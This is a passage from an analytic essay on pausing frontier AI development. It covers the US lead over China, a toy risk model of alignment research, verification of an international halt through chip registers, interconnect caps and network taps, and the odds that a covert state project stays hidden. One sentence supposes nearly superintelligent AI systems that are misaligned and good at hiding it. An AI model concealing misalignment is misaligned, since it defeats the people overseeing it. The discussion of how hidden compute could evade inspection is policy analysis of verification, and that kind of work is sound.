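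### How large the lead is

A company can use its lead to work on alignment only if it has one. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the anonymous critic CA23 thinks Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month. The lead is longer if the other American companies join in, since the closest remaining competitors are then Chinese. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on the research group Epoch's index of AI capability. An American model first exceeded that score six months earlier, on 23 April. In 2025, Scher and colleagues also estimated a lead of about six months.

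Abu Baker concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow down for a month without risking America's lead over China. That seems likely, although one index of released models only roughly shows what companies have in their laboratories. The three would also need to be ahead of every other American company, or the government would need to make the others stop too.

These figures support Buterin's preference for large coalitions on practical grounds. One company stopping alone might have a few weeks before others caught up, and all the American companies together might have half a year. If China joined, the time would depend on developers who are much further behind. Alexander would presumably agree, since he also prefers a global pause, but he and Buterin disagree about what a company should do before it has partners.

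These numbers make a long unilateral stop harder to defend. Using an older estimate of algorithmic progress, Carlsmith calculates that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, catching up would take about 15 months. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, but only to the extent that the remaining companies depended on the ones that had stopped.

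### What alignment research could do with a lead

Six months is valuable only if researchers can make enough progress in that time. In Gan's calibration, each month of safety research lowers the danger at every later level of capability by about 8%. If L is the number of months that companies spend on safety before going any further, and nearly all the danger still lies ahead, the chance of catastrophe is roughly

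P = 1 − exp(−1.39 × e^(−0.086L))

The 1.39 gives the original 75% when L is zero. Companies could also learn faster by moving compute from capability research to safety research. In the same model, moving all of it would make safety research a little over twice as productive.

| Months spent on safety | Risk if the share of compute for safety stays the same | Risk if all research compute goes to safety |
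|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 72% | 68% |
| 6 | 56% | 37% |
| 12 | 39% | 14% |

These estimates slightly overstate the benefit of delay because they ignore accidents during the pause. They suggest that a one-month lead hardly helps, and that a six-month lead is worth having but leaves the risk very high. Cutting the risk to 1% would take nearly five years if safety kept its usual share of compute, or a little over two years if companies moved all their research compute to safety.

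*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) makes a similar judgement on behalf of the AI Futures Project. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead is far shorter, so the group expects that an international agreement would be necessary. This doesn't independently confirm Gan's model, because Gan fitted the rate of learning to the project's own estimates.

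Research might go much faster than this if nearly superintelligent AI systems did most of it, which is why Alexander wants companies to save their lead for the last moment. It might also achieve nothing if those systems were misaligned and good at hiding it. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and admits that it would have many subtle points to get right. One is timing, because companies can't wait until the last safe moment unless they know how far behind their rivals are. A company that overestimates its lead loses the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how far behind rivals are also tempts a leader with a small lead to cut its precautions.

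### Whether a pause is worth the chance that nobody follows

A conditional pause would risk much less of the lead than a permanent stop. Suppose the safety-minded companies have a joint lead of six months. Let R₀ be the risk if they save all of it for the end, R₁ the risk if they pause now and nobody follows, and f the chance that everyone else does follow and adopts the common pace, which brings the risk down to 4.1%. Pausing lowers the expected risk if

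f > (R₁ − R₀) / (R₁ − 4.1%)

If nobody follows a conditional pause of one month, the companies have five months of their lead left instead of six. In the worst case, alignment research done that early is worthless. Then, on the figures behind the first column of risks in the table, R₀ is 56% and R₁ is 59%, so the pause is worthwhile if f is above about 6%. On the more optimistic figures in the other column, f has to be above about 15%. If the month's research would be just as useful now as later, a failed pause adds no risk in this model.

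A permanent stop would give up the whole lead. If the remaining companies then faced the original 75% risk, f would have to be above 26% on the first set of figures and 54% on the second. The thresholds would be higher if those companies were less careful, and lower if they slowed down because they had fewer competitors.

So Alexander has a reasonable case against companies stopping for good with no plan for what happens if others continue, unless alignment research would waste the lead anyway. Irving has a stronger case for trying a short pause first, since it only requires thinking there is a modest chance that others will follow. Nobody knows what that chance is, and the two sides disagree about whether a unilateral stop would raise or lower it. Mowshowitz thinks people who leave the big laboratories and raise the alarm will help the campaign for a global pause, whereas Alexander, as Mowshowitz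 summarises him, thinks the policy makes a global pause less likely.

Lifland proposes a conditional national pause. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Dario Amodei disagrees. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

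Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a serious reason not to pause for years while China continues, but a weaker reason not to pause for a month or two, if the estimate of a six-month gap is about right. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, also thinks campaigners have been too unwilling to admit that it could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

Companies may still find a conditional pause harder to carry out than a simple stop. Irving points out that they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing and why, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A rival might say it had stopped but keep training in private, or pause for a few weeks because its next data centre was late. A set date for resuming would make the promise clearer, but the company would still have to judge by that date whether anyone had really followed.

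## How compliance with a halt could be checked

Anyone who stops in the hope that others will follow needs a way to check whether they have. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. This is hard for a halt because the parties need evidence that something isn't happening. A developer can prove it trained a model by showing the model, but it has no similar way to prove that it trained nothing. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges for AI agreements, along with a conflict between transparency and security, since inspectors who see more could also take away more secrets.

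*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, makes the problem more manageable by splitting it in two. Everyone who owns a large number of AI chips would declare what they own and what they use it for. Inspectors would then check that the declared uses are allowed, by confirming that the declarations are true and that the activities they describe obey the rules. They would also check that there are no undeclared uses, by confirming that no declared site has chip time left over for something else and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips. If all four things are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale, which the paper defines as using thousands of high-end chips for several months.

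A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at declared sites but only 60% at undeclared ones, it will use an undeclared site, and the whole system is only about 60% reliable. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent sources of evidence for every check, and they describe six:

| Source of evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
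|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Most direct view of what a chip computes | Existing features are probably insecure |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-runs of declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
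| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and well tried | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence agencies | Can work without the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

### Counting the chips that already exist

The first step in checking compliance needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which governments report every data centre that houses AI chips and enter the chips in a register. Inspectors then visit the sites and check that a random sample of the registered chips is there. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

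A successful count proves that the registered chips exist and are where their owners say they are, but to find unregistered chips, inspectors have to compare the register with somebody else's records, such as manufacturers' sales figures. For example, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the reports are right, the comparison revealed a gap of about 50,000 processors, though not where they had gone.

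The AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, as Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and the project expects to trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to account for in this estimate, because customer records lead to a buyer who no longer has them. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

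That estimate drew on two methods. The first took the nearly 300,000 H100e allegedly diverted, according to indictments and press investigations, and scaled the figure up by assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each handles. Their medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, respectively. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods depend heavily on guesses about what nobody has observed.

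What this implies for Plan A depends on whose chips the 98.5% refers to. If 660,000 H100e is 3% of the world's compute, the world has about 22 million, and inspectors could miss 330,000 and still meet the target. They would have to find only half the smuggled chips, provided they found everything else. But Alexander also says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's own chips under monitoring. That is much more demanding. Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e by legal purchase or domestic production. Even if inspectors found every one of those, they would also have to find nearly all the smuggled chips:

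| H100e smuggled into China | China's total | Could stay missing at 98.5% | Share of smuggled chips to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 22,000 | 92% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 28,000 | 96% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 42,000 | 97% |

If the median is right and inspectors found half the smuggled chips, they would have located about 82% of China's compute. Inspectors who found 660,000 smuggled H100e also couldn't be sure whether they had found all of them or, at the top of Epoch's range, 41%. For China at the end of 2025, 98.5% therefore looks too optimistic, and a cautious American negotiator would start from a wide range.

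The baseline could improve by the time anyone signs an agreement, because the chips already smuggled will become a smaller share of the total as countries buy more. But smuggling has been growing too, and Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is three times its median for 2024. More promisingly, smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from Beijing. Selling them is legal inside China and dealers advertise them, so a Chinese government that wanted to comply could order owners to register their chips. The United States might help by promising not to punish those who did. Registration would work much better with an honest government than with one that meant to keep some chips back.

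### Following new chips and guarding old ones

New chips are easier to track because, as Scher and Thiergart note, fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Inspectors at each factory could count the chips that leave and follow every shipment to a data centre, where other inspectors would count the chips that arrive. Matching totals would show that nobody had diverted chips made since the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart think that also tracking chipmaking machines could prevent secret production for years, unless highly capable AI found another way to make chips. The inspections need permission from the factories and their governments but hardly any new technology.

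Plan A proposes keeping the chips in jointly audited sites, where inspectors would control who and what went in and out, watch the chips through security cameras and make spot checks. Nuclear treaties provide a precedent for this kind of shared monitoring. This monitoring can show that registered chips have stayed where they are, but not what they are computing. Fewer sites are easier to guard, and companies can still own chips in a building they share with competitors.

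Chips may eventually be able to prove their location. A chip would answer a signal from a server whose position is known. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key, so the method depends on keeping that key secret. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state. They estimated in 2024 that secure new chips would take at least two years. A separate device in a tamper-proof case might take one or two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

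More recent work still relies on guards. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes that people, cameras and sensors will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that can reliably reveal tampering by a highly capable state without such monitoring.

### What the declared sites are computing

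Most proposed halts would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish running a model from training one. One useful clue is how much data the machines exchange. Machines training a model together constantly send each other large updates, while machines answering users' questions exchange little data. A cap on this traffic could therefore make large training runs impractical without much affecting ordinary use.

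In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a limit on communication between two machines with two chips each. Training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while generating text sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. A cap of one megabyte per second allowed all the ordinary uses they tried, except the initial loading of a model. It also stopped training from finishing in a reasonable time, even with a training method designed to need less communication.

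The prototype used only four chips, far fewer than a frontier data centre, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that it was unrealistic in several ways. For example, the inspected company would install the monitoring software itself, so inspectors would need further proof that the company hadn't altered the readings or left out a connection. A real site would also need a higher cap. At 10 megabytes per second, sending one byte for each of a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours, while ordinary training might exchange that much about every ten seconds. But low-communication training methods are improving, and there is little public evidence about how well they work across thousands of machines. A rough extrapolation from one published training run suggests that they could reduce the slowdown to about tenfold.

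The slowdown needed at monitored sites depends on how much compute the inventory misses. If 0.1% of the world's compute is unmonitored, slowing training a thousandfold at monitored sites makes them, taken together, about as useful to a cheat as the unmonitored chips. Slowing it further gains little. If 1.5% is unmonitored, a slowdown of about 67-fold has the same effect. A tenfold slowdown would be too little in either case.

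A more thorough method is to record what goes in and out of a site and check some of it later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device called a network tap on every wire carrying information between a data centre and the outside world. The tap calculates a hash of the data, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives the hashes and the company keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the company has to supply the matching data to a secure computer. In the fuller system that Cankaya describes, this computer repeats the data centre's work and reports only whether the results match, plus anything else the two sides have agreed to disclose.

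Random checks reliably catch large violations but usually miss small ones. If inspectors repeat one computation in every thousand, a company with 3,000 false records has a 95% chance of being caught, while a company with ten has a 1% chance.

A matching result proves that the company ran the program it said it ran. Inspectors still have to decide whether that program was training a model, and nobody has a reliable general test for this. One solution would be to allow only approved models and code. Another would be to limit how much data and computation can be used to produce each output, because answering a question takes far less of both than a large training run. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, but the proposed methods need more testing.

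Someone must also own the computer that repeats the work. Inspectors can trust the result if the computer is theirs, but the company then risks losing its secrets, and they have less reason to trust the result if the company owns it. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would avoid this tradeoff. In small experiments, though, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation, so inspectors could use it only on a tiny sample of the work.

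Plan A would also periodically wipe the machines' memory so that a forbidden model couldn't build up there. In a first test by Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors a clearer view than any of this, but Baker and colleagues think the current ones are probably insecure. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices are much cheaper, at least at the edge of a site. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps there would initially cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the site is harder.

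*Introducing Plan A* gives one to two years to get the monitoring technology ready. That may be possible for the simpler parts, since Cankaya's system could in principle use off-the-shelf components. But in 2026 the think tank IFP was still recommending that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests nobody had built one. Governments that agreed to a halt now would have to rely on guards, cameras, interviews and spies for at least the first year.

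### Looking for undeclared sites

Countries can do some of the searching without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten methods into those a nation can use alone, those that need access for inspectors, and those that need agreements about hardware. Satellite images belong to the first group. They can show a large new building with heavy power and cooling equipment, which gives inspectors a reason to ask for a visit, but the absence of such a building proves very little about compliance.

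Scher and Thiergart think searches might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but they wouldn't rely on finding smaller ones. Five thousand H100s need about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide can draw over ten megawatts, and more than 80% of data centre power goes to computing other than AI. Inspecting all of them would be slow and often unwelcome, since some run classified government networks. Developers can also split a training run across several sites, so inspectors can't concentrate on the largest ones.

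For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than hunt for data centres, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite searches only as a supplement. Tracking seems right for chips made after an agreement, but it helps less with the smuggled chips in Epoch's estimate, whose whereabouts are already unknown. Inspectors would have to search for those with the methods Scher and Thiergart trust least.

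People may be the best source of information about an undeclared site. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many construction workers, suppliers and maintenance staff. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. A government would choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chance could be much lower. Baker and colleagues suggest raising it with anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors. Such programmes could start quickly, but they would become less effective if AI systems took over the engineering and fewer people knew what a project was doing.

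### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a government is cheating, and that inspectors would catch 70% of governments that cheat. Out of 100 governments like this one, 30 would cheat and inspectors would catch 21 of them. The other nine would have clean records, along with the 70 honest governments. A clean record therefore lowers the observer's estimate of the chance of cheating from 30% to 9 in 79, or about 11%.

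In general, if q is the chance of cheating before the inspection and D is the chance that inspectors detect it, the chance that a government with a clean record is cheating is

q(1 − D) / (1 − qD)

| Chance of detection (D) | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% | 24% | 43% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 11% | 23% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Even with a clean record, the chance of cheating is zero only if detection is certain or nobody would have cheated anyway. Observers who started with different suspicions can reasonably disagree about the same record. If checks catch 90% of cheating, someone who initially put the chance of cheating at 10% would lower it to about 1%, while someone who started at 50% would lower it to about 9%.

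Nobody has measured D for an AI agreement. The 25% row uses Epoch AI's median assumption for the share of chip smuggling that gets detected, which draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, finding no violations would be very weak evidence of compliance. Treaty inspectors should detect more, because they could enter buildings and question staff, which American export officials mostly can't do in China.

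As with Dung and Mai's safeguards, combining sources of evidence helps only if they fail for different reasons. Six sources that each have a 40% chance of detecting a violation would together detect 95% of violations if they were independent, but only 40% if they all missed the same violations. Likewise, a government that passes the same flawed test every year for ten years has given little more evidence of honesty than it had after the first.

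Good inspections also reduce q, since a government that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. Cankaya uses a standard condition from computer security, in which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 70%, the penalty has to be at least 1.43 times the gain. A penalty of that size may deter a company that wants a slightly better product, but it might not deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rivals, because no penalty would seem large enough.

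D may also fall as AI improves. Scher and Thiergart point out that today's most serious hacking operations might involve about 1,000 people, whereas a state with expert-level AI could assign the equivalent of 100,000. AI could help the inspectors too, but they can't quickly replace security hardware already installed in millions of chips. Scher and Thiergart think designing verification methods now for use against superintelligent AI is probably futile.

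### Why research is harder to check than training

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing it, but research into better methods can begin with a few people and a small experiment. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of most of their analysis, partly because checking it would be so intrusive. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, so inspectors who wanted to account for every group of a few dozen AI chips would also have to keep track of consumers' computers.

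Small experiments are hard to find even at declared sites. At a data centre with 100,000 chips, an experiment on 100 of them uses 0.1% of the capacity. If power meters can account for the site's computing only to within 2%, the experiment is a twentieth of the margin of error. More precise instruments would help, but many forms of legal work look similar to banned experiments from outside. Someone trying to run an existing model with less computing may also discover a way to train new models with less.

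Whistleblowers are also less likely. With the same 1% chance per person as before, a team of 20 has an 18% chance of producing one. Inspectors can stop a training run by seizing the chips, but they have no comparable way to stop an idea. Even if they find the team, the discovery may fit in a short document that somebody has already copied.

One commenter on *AI 2040* feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading new knowledge about AI. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, controlling the chips would slow most of the research too. But the 90% is one person's estimate, and the remaining 10% would include the discoveries inspectors are least likely to notice.

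The first commenter suggested that American and Chinese officials could work in each other's laboratories and keep important discoveries from the public. A reply pointed out that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could use it without the other finding out. Plan A favors openness, partly on the grounds that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

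A research ban could still slow progress by cutting off funding and publication, even if some violations went undetected. But finding no banned research would be much weaker evidence of compliance than finding no banned large training runs.

### Deciding what an anomaly means

Inspectors will often find something odd that isn't proof of cheating. A mismatch between a company's records and the repeated computation might come from a faulty chip, a mistake in the inspectors' software or a forbidden training run. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of computations a day, so even one false alarm per million would mean several every day. Cheats will have less to fear if officials dismiss every alarm as a malfunction, but the agreement will quickly collapse if they treat every one as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example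 of what overconfidence about ambiguous technical evidence can lead to.

Suppose a full inspection detects 90% of cheating but also leads to false accusations against 10% of honest governments. If 30% of governments cheat, an accusation is correct 79% of the time. If only 5% cheat, it is correct 32% of the time. A single accusation is therefore weaker evidence when fewer governments cheat, and it would be reckless to bomb a data centre because of one.

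The parties can agree beforehand on how to respond to a suspected violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site or the people concerned more closely, and then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that some or all of the suspect's declared chips be switched off during the investigation. Countries could also impose partial penalties, so nobody could get away with a series of small, ambiguous violations. If a company has clearly cheated, its government's behaviour may help show whether the government was involved, because an honest government should usually notice and report the violation before foreign inspectors do.

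Somebody still has to decide when an explanation is good enough, and may have strong reasons to prefer one answer. A government may not want to lose a treaty it has just negotiated, or may be looking for an excuse to leave it. Plan A describes some hypothetical failures in which the monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies or convince themselves that a dangerous project is safe. An agreed procedure makes such self-deception harder, especially if several countries see the evidence, but it can't force anyone to act. Switching off the declared chips also wouldn't stop a secret project on chips that the inspectors never found.

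## Whether a secret project could break a halt

A secret project can cause a catastrophe only if a government decides to run one, nobody finds it in time, it makes fast enough progress, and the AI it builds turns out to be catastrophic. The risk from one party is therefore

P = a × h × s × d

where a is the chance that the party tries, h the chance that its project stays hidden if it tries, s the chance that a hidden project gets far enough, and d the chance of catastrophe if it does. The product a × h × s is the chance of a successful breach, which earlier calculations called c.

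With invented values of 30%, 40%, 25% and 50%, the risk is 1.5%. It is small because all four things have to happen, but they aren't independent. A larger project makes faster progress but is easier to find. A government that expects inspectors to catch it is less likely to try, so those that do try will tend to have good reason to think they can hide.

### Whether a government would try

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would want a covert project, because governments willing to sign such a drastic deal would be afraid of AI. The commenter can't see who else could hide 100,000 chips. Someone replies that fear doesn't remove the temptation, because each country can still gain power over the other by going somewhat further than would be best for both, and that if they think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on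 a lower limit and then cheat on that.

Suppose, for illustration, that a small secret advance beyond the limit gives a country 3 points of power, takes 3 points from its rival, and creates a danger that does 2 points of harm to each. The cheating country gains 1 point overall and its rival loses 5, so the two would be right to ban the advance, but each would still like to make it. If fear leads them to count the danger as 4 points of harm instead of 2, a country that cheated would lose a point, so it would no longer want to go ahead. But frightened governments would also choose a lower limit, and the next step above that limit might again do only 2 points of harm.

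The reply is right that fear alone can't hold a treaty together, but it is less convincing for a halt near today's level of AI. A government would gain little from a model slightly better than the ones everybody can use, and would risk sanctions or an air strike by building it. The large gain would come from superintelligence, which a frightened government expects to be fatal. Fear probably deters a deliberate secret attempt at superintelligence better than it deters small violations, though a government that begins with small violations may find reasons to continue.

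According to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog, a covert project in the *AI 2040* scenario has less than a 10% chance of success, so it wouldn't be worth attempting. But a 10% chance would be worth taking if the gain from success were more than nine times the loss from failure, as it might be for a leader who expects lasting supremacy.

The deal would slow the United States, which gives Beijing a good reason to sign. But Beijing would get that slowdown whether or not it cheated, and could lose it if Washington discovered the cheating.

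Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published the article in July. They expect American companies to more or less obey a treaty because of the rule of law, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that nobody in China does. They also think China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They want the United States to deny China advanced technology and move as fast as it can.

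Their evidence comes from trade agreements that they say China has evaded, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet arms control and the diversion of restricted chips. This gives some reason for suspicion but doesn't show what Beijing would do with foreign inspectors in its data centres. They also don't consider that Chinese leaders might fear superintelligence as a threat to themselves. They are probably right that courts, Congress and the press would make a large American project harder to hide. Even so, the United States built the atomic bomb with more than 100,000 workers and kept it secret from the public, though not from Soviet spies.

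Washington might also cheat. It would begin with more chips than Beijing, and officials who believed Dodge and Hochberg would have a reason to keep a secret project as insurance. Chinese officials who suspected this would also have a reason to keep one.

Smaller groups could also attempt a secret project. When MIRI's researchers discussed covert projects, a commenter asked about drug cartels, which have money and might recruit researchers who lost their jobs in the halt. One MIRI researcher replied that few people have the necessary skills, and that cartels wouldn't find many discarded chips because people could still use monitored chips legally. The reply seems right as long as dangerous AI requires thousands of chips.

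### How the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975 and banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet government expanded its programme instead, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also did legitimate pharmaceutical work. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, and some estimates exceed 60,000. They prepared diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

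Western governments had clues. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons programme, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the argument went on for more than a decade. Western intelligence learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, when the violation had lasted about 17 years.

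This should reduce confidence that whistleblowers would expose a secret project. If the programme had an average of 30,000 staff between 1975 and Pasechnik's defection, one decisive informant emerged from about 435,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a covert AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 2% chance of producing one in ten years. A single case is a poor basis for a rate, and Soviet citizens couldn't easily leave the country. Still, this case makes the 1% chance per person used earlier look very high for a closed society with carefully chosen staff.

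An AI agreement could have much better checks than the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors or agreed system for verifying compliance. Biological weapons also need fairly ordinary equipment that vaccine and drug makers use, whereas large AI projects need specialised chips from a small number of factories. But those chips have many legal uses, which offer the same kind of cover as Biopreparat's pharmaceutical work.

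Discovering a secret superintelligence project late could also be more dangerous than discovering a secret weapons program late. In 1989 the weapons existed, but nobody had used them in a war, so there was still time to act on Pasechnik's information. An informant who came forward 14 years into a secret superintelligence project might be too late.

Mistaken suspicion of the United States may have been one motive for Soviet cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons programme, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991. Earlier visits might have removed this motive, at least for officials who sincerely believed the American programme still existed.

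### How much compute a project could hide

The AI Futures Project has modelled covert AI projects in more detail than anyone else, but it modelled them under Plan A's slowdown, not a halt. It assumes that the United States enforces the deal competently and that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal starts. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate is about 0.5%. One of Plan A's co-authors thinks an American project could probably hide a similar amount, but the team has studied that case less closely.

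In the scenario, the Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the world's compute, half the median estimate. But only about half of the 200 million are working on AI research and development, so the project has 0.5% of the compute used for research. *Introducing Plan A* uses a larger figure of 1.5%, because it assumes that China hides as much as it possibly can. If the 2029 total is used for all of these figures, they compare as follows:

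| Share of the world's compute | H100e | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | Low end of the 80% range |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | Covert project in the scenario |
| 0.5% | 1 million | Median estimate |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | High end of the 80% range |
| 1.5% | 3 million | Worst case in *Introducing Plan A* |

A commenter who had read the underlying analysis gave the median as 1.5 million H100e. That is 0.5% of 300 million, so the figure probably refers to a later date, when the world has more chips. A member of the team replied that the 1.5 million doesn't yet account for the chance that somebody detects the project.

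The number of hidden chips matters more than the percentage. Half a million H100e would be 0.25% of the world's compute in 2029, but about 2.3% of the 22 million H100e that Epoch AI's figures imply existed at the end of 2025. As the world builds more chips, inspectors have to account for a larger share of them to keep the same number from going missing. A halt that also limited chip production would make their work easier.

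A MIRI researcher guesses that AI chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed treaty. The top of that range is below Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips already smuggled into China, so the researcher is assuming that governments would find many of those chips.

### How fast a hidden project would move

In *AI 2040*, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, and an open race would have produced superintelligence in about 2031. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement calculated that the covert Chinese project wouldn't produce it until about 2044, and asked why one year's work would take more than ten years. A team member answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it.

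A rough calculation makes this plausible. The secret project has 500,000 H100e, 200 times less than the roughly 100 million in open research before the deal. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, the secret project is about 14 times slower, so work that would have taken open research a year takes it until 2044. The AI Futures Project used a different model, and some of its figures don't fit this one. *Introducing Plan A* says that even a country with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade, whereas the square-root rule gives about six years.

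The delay also depends on how close the world is to superintelligence when the halt begins. At a fourteenth of the speed, five years of remaining work would take 70 years, but three months of remaining work would take three and a half years. A member of the Plan A team says that covert projects become much more worrying if a deal starts after AI can automate the coding in AI research. This is a strong argument for halting early, since inspectors can't make up for a late start by finding a few more chips.

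Hidden chips also wear out. One commenter thinks most AI chips break after about five years of use, though MIRI's researchers know of no good estimates. If chips lasted five years on average and failed at a constant rate, only 6% of the original stock would still work after 14 years. If they lasted ten years on average, a quarter would. A project that couldn't replace its chips might therefore take much longer than a simple comparison of compute suggests.

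A secret project is also more likely to be discovered the longer it runs. If other countries have a 10% chance of finding it each year, it has a 23% chance of staying hidden for 14 years. If they have a 20% chance each year, it has a 4% chance. In *AI 2040*, detection improves greatly because people use advanced AI to invent reliable lie detectors and better monitoring. One member of the *AI 2040* project thinks such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely in a world like that. If AI were halted at today's level, people might never invent them.

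Under Plan A, a hidden project would have to finish before 2040, when everyone else expects to build superintelligence, but under an eighty-year halt it could go more slowly. A reply defending Plan A describes a covert project with 100,000 chips in a world that has dismantled its chip industry. By 2040 the project has improved its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred and is a few years from automating AI research, while other countries are still negotiating. The same chips would give much less of an advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has better AI and far more compute. The AI Futures Project's estimates of success therefore can't simply be applied to a permanent halt.

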